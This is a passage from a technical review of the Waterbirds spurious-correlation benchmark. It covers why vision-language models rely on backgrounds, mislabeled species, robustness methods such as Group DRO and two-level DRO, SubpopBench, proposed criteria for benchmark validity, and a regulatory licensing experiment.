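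Qwen3-VL dates from 2025, and its score is a poor guide to the much stronger chat models of late 2026.

### Three explanations for the remaining gap

A vision-language model might misclassify a gull in a forest because it relies on the background, because it doesn't associate gulls with the label "waterbird", or because it handles composite images poorly. The evidence is strongest for the first explanation.

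*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) tests this directly by replacing the outputs of ten components in each model with their averages over the dataset. The chosen components were those most associated with location but not with birds. Worst-group accuracy rose significantly in every model tested, and average accuracy rose too. These gains would be hard to explain if the models simply couldn't recognize the birds. The experiment used a rebuilt version of Waterbirds without stray birds in the backgrounds, which removes one source of wrong labels.

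Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used GPT-4.1 to check whether chat models gave the environment as a reason for their answers on Waterbirds, and all of them did at significant rates. On CelebA, none mentioned using gender to judge hair color. Stated reasons aren't always the real ones, but on Waterbirds they agree with the gaps in accuracy. Using the environment is also not unreasonable when the model hasn't been told that the backgrounds are random, since a bird on a lake usually is a waterbird.

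A model that doesn't know which birds count as waterbirds should make errors on matching backgrounds too, and both ViT-L/14 and LLaVA make many. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022) similarly argues that large models such as CLIP may lack the detailed knowledge this task needs. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that more specific descriptions of the birds consistently improved worst-group accuracy, while the surrounding wording had little effect. The definition in the SpurLens prompt only partly solves the problem, because a model that knows gadwalls are waterbirds still has to recognize a gadwall. A cleaner test would ask the model for the species and then use a lookup table to assign the label.

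A model can also rely more on the background because it can't identify the bird. On Spawrious, a dataset of generated dog pictures, the CLIP model that scored 31.5% on Waterbirds had worst-group accuracies of 79.6% to 92.4%. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that dogs are common in pretraining data and that the breeds have no strong natural link to the landscapes behind them, either of which could explain the difference.

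The least tested explanation is that pasted images confuse the models. Birds on matching backgrounds are pasted too, so a problem that affected all pasted images equally would lower accuracy without creating a gap between backgrounds. Pasting could create a gap only if birds look more artificial on mismatched backgrounds, for instance because the light on a gull looks wrong against bamboo. Researchers could test this by showing a model each bird in its original photograph, pasted onto a matching background, and pasted onto a mismatched one. The drop in accuracy from the original to the matching background would measure the effect of pasting, and any further drop would measure the effect of the mismatch. None of the studies above made this comparison.

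### Whether the photographs were in the pretraining data

The bird photographs in CUB have been public since 2011, and vision-language models train on large collections of images from the web, so their training data likely includes some of these photographs. None of these studies reports checking for this overlap. Outsiders can't search the 400 million image-text pairs used to train the original CLIP because OpenAI has not released them, but they could search open collections such as LAION.

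Overlap between a model's training data and the original bird photographs could hide the model's reliance on the background or increase it. A model that had seen a photograph with the caption "western gull" might recognize the same gull in a forest, which would raise accuracy on both backgrounds. But it might equally have learned to associate the gull with the sea behind it. The finished Waterbirds images have also been public since 2019, and a model trained on them could have learned the artificial correlation between bird and background. A new test set, made with the same script from photographs taken after the model's training data was collected, would avoid both problems.

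## Whether Waterbirds results hold on altered data and other benchmarks

To test how far Waterbirds results hold, researchers can correct the dataset's labels, change the species in its smallest group or replace its backgrounds. They can also check whether the methods that do best on Waterbirds do best on other datasets.

### Landbirds labeled as waterbirds

Some of the landbirds in Waterbirds are mislabeled as waterbirds. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, reported the errors, attributed them to similar species names and published a corrected version. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (October 2025) names the three species: the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark. All three names contain the letters "tern", and "tern" is on the original list of waterbirds, so a text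 search that matched parts of words probably caused the errors.

CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so the three species account for roughly 175 images, or 6% to 7% of those labeled "waterbird". A classifier that identified every bird correctly would therefore score only about 93% on waterbirds on land. Several leading methods score close to that. A network can score higher by learning the wrong labels, because the same species are also mislabeled in the training set. ConvNeXt Large probably did this. It reached 97.2% after a refit of its last layer, which allows only about 18 errors among the 642 test images of waterbirds on land, and roughly 43 of those images are mislabeled.

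Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also removed images whose backgrounds already contained birds, since a picture labeled "landbird" could show a real duck behind the pasted sparrow. On the cleaned dataset, they compared ERM and Group DRO with their own method, MaskTune, which needs no group labels. MaskTune uses a heatmap to find the parts of each training image that most influenced an ERM network, covers them, and trains the network for one more epoch on the covered images so that it has to rely on other cues.

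| Method, on the cleaned dataset | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.8% | 94.0% |
| MaskTune | 86.4% | 93.0% |
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 94.4% |

They credit the two corrections with raising ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60% to 80.8%. But the 60% comes from the 2019 paper, not from a run with their own training settings. Other researchers have reached 85.5% by carefully tuning ERM on the original labels, so differences in training could explain much of the rise.

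The comparison in the October 2025 paper is cleaner because only the labels change. With corrected labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%, which removed more than a third of its errors in that group. The 3.5-point gain is larger than most differences between leading methods, so scores on the corrected and original versions don't belong in the same ranking.

### Different species in the smallest group

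Group DRO's guarantee covers changes in the proportions of the groups, but not changes within a group. The training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so the birds in that group could easily differ from those in images the model is later given.

To test this, the October 2025 paper restricts waterbirds on land to waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, in the training set and to seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, in the test set. The other groups keep their species, so the network trains on seabirds over water and must then recognize them on land. In a similar change to CelebA, none of the blond men wear glasses in the training set and all of them do in the test set.

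The paper compares its method, a two-level form of DRO, with four others that use group labels. PDE starts with a small group-balanced training set and gradually expands it, and LISA trains on blended images. In this comparison, DFR refits the last layer on training images. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, species changed | CelebA, original | CelebA, glasses changed |
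|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| DFR | 90.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 84.4% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| Two-level DRO | 90.8% | 93.7% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

The largest drop the paper highlights is on CelebA, where PDE fell 34.7 points, from 91.0% to 56.3%. On Waterbirds, PDE lost 5.9 points, and its results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

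When both versions of the dataset use corrected labels, changing the species lowers Group DRO from 94.1% to 91.7% and two-level DRO from 95.1% to 93.7%. Group DRO appears to improve only when the changed version, which has corrected labels, is compared with the original, which does not. The paper doesn't give the corrected comparison for the other three methods. If corrected labels help them as much as they help Group DRO, LISA loses nearly 14 points instead of 10.

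The losses are much smaller on Waterbirds than on CelebA, plausibly because a network trained on Waterbirds can learn what a gull looks like from the many gulls over water.

### DRO on two levels

Two-level DRO prepares for the worst mixture of groups, as Group DRO does, and also for changes within each group. Let $z$ be the features of a training image. The method allows each image's features to move by a distance of up to $\epsilon_g$ and minimizes the loss after the most harmful move:

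$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\, \mathbb{E}_g\Big[\max_{\lVert z' - z\rVert \le \epsilon_g} \ell(z', y)\Big], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_g$ is the average over group $g$, $q_g$ is the group's weight and $n_g$ is its number of training images. The label $y$ stays the same. Smaller groups get a larger distance because their training images represent the whole group less reliably. On the standard training set, the distance for waterbirds on land is about eight times the distance for landbirds on land, since $\sqrt{3{,}498/56} \approx 7.9$.

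Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a group at random, draw an image from it and compute the image's features.
2. Move the features one step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and pull them back if they have gone farther than $\epsilon_g$.
3. Compute the loss on the moved features and use it to update the group weights, as in Group DRO.
4. Update the network, also using the moved features.

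For small distances, the loss after the move is approximately

$$\ell(z, y) + \epsilon_g \lVert \nabla_z \ell(z, y)\rVert,$$

so the method penalizes a network whose answer depends too sensitively on small changes in the features. Unlike Group DRO's group adjustment, which also depends on $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, this extra term changes what the network learns from each image.

The method has no information about how the birds will change. It guards against small harmful changes in any direction, but the difference between a mallard and a puffin may be larger or of another kind. On Waterbirds with the changed species, the method beats Group DRO by 2.0 points, which is less than twice the standard error if the errors are independent. The evidence is stronger on CelebA, where it beats the best older method by 11.5 points, though its score still drops 18.3 points under the change.

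### SubpopBench and four kinds of shift

While the species experiment alters one group in a familiar dataset, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 methods across 12 datasets in *Change is Hard*. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, includes photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. For each method on each dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters and then trained the best one three times. In total they trained more than 10,000 models.

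They treat an image $x$ as a combination of core features $c$, such as the bird, and attributes $a$, such as the background. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the label is then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(c \mid y)}{P(c)} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, c)}{P(a \mid c)} \cdot P(y).$$

The first factor should stay the same between training and testing. The second can change with the attributes, and the third with the frequency of the labels.

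Waterbirds illustrates the second factor if the background depends only on the type of bird. In the training set, 5.0% of waterbirds are on land, compared with 74.1% of all birds. A land background multiplies the probability of "waterbird" by $0.050/0.741 \approx 0.07$, and a water background multiplies it by about 3.7. In the test set, both multipliers are 1, so a model that has learned the training multipliers makes mistakes.

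This framework defines four basic kinds of shift, and a dataset can have several. Waterbirds has the first three. To see which part of a network needs correcting, Yang and colleagues balanced the data either only while training the last layer or only while training the layers that produce the features. The last two columns show how worst-group accuracy changed relative to ERM.

| Kind of shift | Problem in the training data | Balanced last layer | Balanced features |
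|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with the label | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute generalization | Some attributes are missing | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The comparison of complete methods showed a similar pattern. When no group labels were available, existing methods consistently beat ERM under spurious correlation and class imbalance. For example, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds and from 41.7% to 75.8% on CheXpert. The methods improved little on ERM under attribute imbalance and not at all overall under attribute generalization. On MultiNLI, which the benchmark classifies as attribute imbalance, the best method beat ERM by only 0.4 points.

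Larger pretraining datasets helped across more kinds of shift. For a base-size vision transformer trained with ERM, pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures instead of ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy from 51.2% to 82.7% on Waterbirds and from 20.0% to 50.0% on NICO++, which tests attribute generalization.

SubpopBench also offers a way to choose models without group labels, by taking the one with the highest accuracy on its worst class. On six datasets, this lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points compared with choosing by the test results. Choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points.

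High worst-group accuracy can come with more false positives. On CelebA, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 62.6% to 90.4%, but the share of blond predictions that were correct fell from 76.4% to 63.2%.

### First on Waterbirds, second-worst on NICO++

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared SubpopBench's published scores and found that different benchmarks often favor different methods. When group labels were available, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, at 91.0%, but the second-lowest on NICO++, at 23.7%. Across all methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

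NICO++ has photographs of 60 kinds of animals, plants and objects in six settings, such as grass, rock or dim light. Some of the 360 combinations have no training images. SubpopBench classifies NICO++ as having every kind of shift it defines except spurious correlation, so methods that do well on Waterbirds won't necessarily do well on NICO++.

The negative correlation is weak, however. Recalculated from the 19 published pairs of scores, it is about −0.15, and it becomes about +0.18 without DFR. With so few methods, neither value is clearly different from zero. These scores therefore give little basis for predicting a method's result on NICO++ from its result on Waterbirds, and they don't show that doing well on one means doing badly on the other.

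DFR's poor result also depends on how it used the group labels. With hundreds of groups to balance, DFR probably refit the last layer on very few images from each. Its average accuracy on NICO++ was also lower than ERM's, at 75.6% compared with 84.5%. In SubpopBench's experiments without group labels, DFR could balance only the classes, and it had the highest worst-group accuracy on both datasets, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++.

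Worst-group accuracy on NICO++ is very noisy. Several methods scored exactly 25.0%, 33.3% or 40.0% in all three runs, which suggests that the worst groups have only three to five test images. If so, one more correct answer could raise a score by 20 points or more. Focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult examples, tied for fifteenth on NICO++ in the published scores but came first when Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves.

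The winner on Waterbirds also changed in Bell and colleagues' own runs, where LISA came first with 87.0%. The published scores that put DFR first come from models chosen by their worst-group accuracy on the test set, which shows the best each method could do but would be cheating in a normal comparison. Bell and colleagues used the validation set instead. LISA was already second in the published results, at 88.7%, so a change of 2.3 points was enough to reverse the order.

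They report similar disagreements among the WILDS datasets, using the original baseline results. Those results cover only four methods, too few for a reliable correlation.

### Three tests of a benchmark

Because benchmarks disagree, Bell and colleagues propose three properties that a good test of spurious correlations should have:

- *ERM failure*: a network trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
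- *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- *Convergent validity*: the benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that test something similar.

The third test requires a measure of what a benchmark tests. A simple one is the statistical link between label and attribute, but this does not account for how easily a network can use the attribute. If every background in Waterbirds were replaced with random noise, the recorded background labels would still correlate with the bird labels, but no network could learn anything from the backgrounds themselves.

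Bell and colleagues therefore train two networks, one with ERM and one with group reweighting. They compare the two on the worst group in the test set:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{images, reweighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{images, ERM network})}.$$

A high $K$ means that the worst group becomes much easier to classify when training discourages the network from using the attribute. Waterbirds has a $K$ of 1.32. If this is an average per image in natural logarithms, reweighting multiplies the probability the network assigns to the correct label by about 3.7 on a typical image from the worst group, for example from 20% to 75%.

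In experiments with altered versions of Waterbirds, $K$ mostly behaved as intended. It rose when the background matched the bird more often or when noise obscured the birds, and fell when noise obscured the backgrounds. Random errors in the background labels made $K$ less reliable, so accurate group labels are necessary. Replacing the reweighted network with one trained by Group DRO hardly changed the values, and the two versions had a correlation of 0.97.

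Convergent validity is scored by correlating the methods' results on one benchmark with their results on each of the others, then measuring how quickly the correlation falls as the difference in $K$ grows. Waterbirds scores 0.41, so its correlation with another benchmark falls by about 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$.

They also built two new datasets. Citybirds uses the Waterbirds script and group sizes but puts the birds in front of streets, downtowns, farms and fields. Animals vs. Plants contains photographs from Europe and Asia, and the continent is too hard to recognize to be a useful cue. These are the main results:

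| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | LISA |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | Reweighting |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | DFR |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | Class-balanced loss (applied to groups) |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | Group DRO |
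| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | LISA |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | Equal sampling |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | Classifier retraining |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | Group DRO |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | Group DRO |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.14 | not given | not given | Focal loss |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three tests, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail the third. The tests have no fixed pass marks. Animals vs. Plants passes the second test with a value of 2.96, while ImageNetBG fails it with 2.16.

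They oppose using CelebA at all, despite its good scores, because its binary gender labels could reinforce harmful views. They also stress that MultiNLI's poor result is a criticism of how researchers have adapted it, since its creators did not design it to test spurious correlations.

### Whether benchmarks with similar K agree

Convergent validity rests on the doubtful assumption that benchmarks with a similar $K$ should rank methods similarly. $K$ is a single number, and different problems can produce the same value. Waterbirds and CheXpert differ in $K$ by only 0.03, but Waterbirds has birds pasted onto backgrounds, while CheXpert has X-rays with groups defined by race and gender. SubpopBench also lists spurious correlation among the shifts in Waterbirds but not among those in CheXpert.

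The top scores of Waterbirds and Citybirds also support each other. The two datasets have the same birds, group sizes and $K$, so they should agree strongly. That agreement counts as evidence for both, though it may arise because one is nearly a copy of the other. A fairer test would recalculate the Waterbirds score without Citybirds.

The best method differs even between these two datasets. Reweighting came first on Citybirds with 90.5%, two points ahead of LISA, while LISA came first on Waterbirds, 0.3 points ahead of reweighting. Both gaps are small enough that sampling error could explain them.

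Bell and colleagues acknowledge that $K$ values from a language model aren't comparable with those from an image model, so they leave CivilComments out of the experiment below. The same objection applies to the convergent validity of the text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI.

That experiment tests whether $K$ is useful in practice. For each of eight datasets, they found the benchmark with the closest $K$ and used the method that did best on it. They compared this with using one method everywhere, either Group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, or equal sampling of the groups, which had the best average over the benchmarks they considered valid. The table shows worst-group accuracies.

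| Dataset | Group DRO | Equal sampling | Winner on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |

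These results weakly support choosing a method by $K$. Doing so gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++. But most of the gains were small, and on MetaShift it scored 7.7 points below equal sampling. Averaged over the eight datasets, it was about 0.5 points worse than always using equal sampling and about 0.3 points better than always using Group DRO.

The case for Waterbirds doesn't depend on $K$, though. ERM fails on it in the expected way, methods get different scores, and methods that work on it still work when cities and farms replace forests and lakes as backgrounds. It is a sound test of one narrow ability, recognizing an object when a strong, known cue suggests the wrong answer and training has included a few such cases.

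The rankings are a much poorer guide to other problems. SubpopBench found that the methods that help with spurious correlations do little when attributes are rare or missing in training. In the species experiment, methods that had scored within about 1.5 points of each other on ordinary Waterbirds differed more widely. Bell and colleagues found that a few simple methods, including reweighting, equal sampling and Group DRO, did consistently well across their benchmarks. Someone with a new dataset could reasonably start with these instead of the latest top scorer on Waterbirds.

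### Licensing models that don't rely on the background

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (March 2026) used Waterbirds for a different purpose. They propose that companies prove to a regulator that their models meet a standard, without revealing the models' weights or training data. A company pays an entry fee and receives a license that limits how much it can earn from its model, based on the model's results on test data. The regulator designs the licenses so that a company can expect a profit if its model meets the standard, but can't expect to earn back the fee if the model fails. A company that knows its model is poor then has no reason to enter the market.

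They prove that such a system can work perfectly only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. Convex means that any random mixture of two failing models also fails.

A minimum worst-group accuracy does not satisfy this condition. Suppose the minimum is 75%. Model G is right on 95% of landbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land, and model H has the reverse accuracies, so both fail. But if a company flips a coin for each image to decide which model answers, it is right 77.5% of the time in both groups and passes. Its expected earnings under any license are the average of what G and H would earn. If neither model would earn enough to cover the fee, the mixture wouldn't either, even though it passes. The regulator therefore has to exclude some services that pass or admit some that fail.

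Singh and colleagues suggest replacing worst-group accuracy with a weighted average of the group accuracies. This avoids the problem but lets high accuracy on one group offset low accuracy on another. Another option is to enlarge the set of failing results until it is convex, but this excludes some acceptable models.

In the Waterbirds experiment, they took a third approach and defined failure by example. The failing set consists of the results of a ResNet-50 trained with ERM, the results of random guessing, and all mixtures of the two. A second ResNet-50, trained with Group DRO, played the part of the acceptable model. After $n$ test results $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the value of a model's license is

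$$\min\left\{C \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q(z_i)}{P^*(z_i)},\; R\right\},$$

where $C = 15$ is the entry fee and $R = 250$ is the highest value allowed. $Q(z_i)$ is the probability of the result for the model under test, and $P^*(z_i)$ is its probability under the most similar member of the failing set. The license reaches its cap once the results are about 17 times as likely under $Q$ as under $P^*$, since $250/15 \approx 16.7$.

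The first 300 test images were used to find $P^*$. After that, the Group DRO model's license grew to the cap of 250, while the ERM model could not recover its fee of 15. Nearly all the difference came from birds on mismatched backgrounds. On the other images, the two models' results were about equally likely, so those images hardly affected the licenses. A regulator would therefore need to have enough rare cases in the test data and know in advance which cue to test.

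The ERM model was bound to fail, because the regulator had used that model's own results to help define failure. The experiment shows that the procedure can distinguish a Group DRO model from a known bad example, but not that it would detect an unfamiliar bad model. Under this definition, any model whose results lie outside the failing set counts as acceptable, which could include one that does even worse than the ERM model on waterbirds on land.
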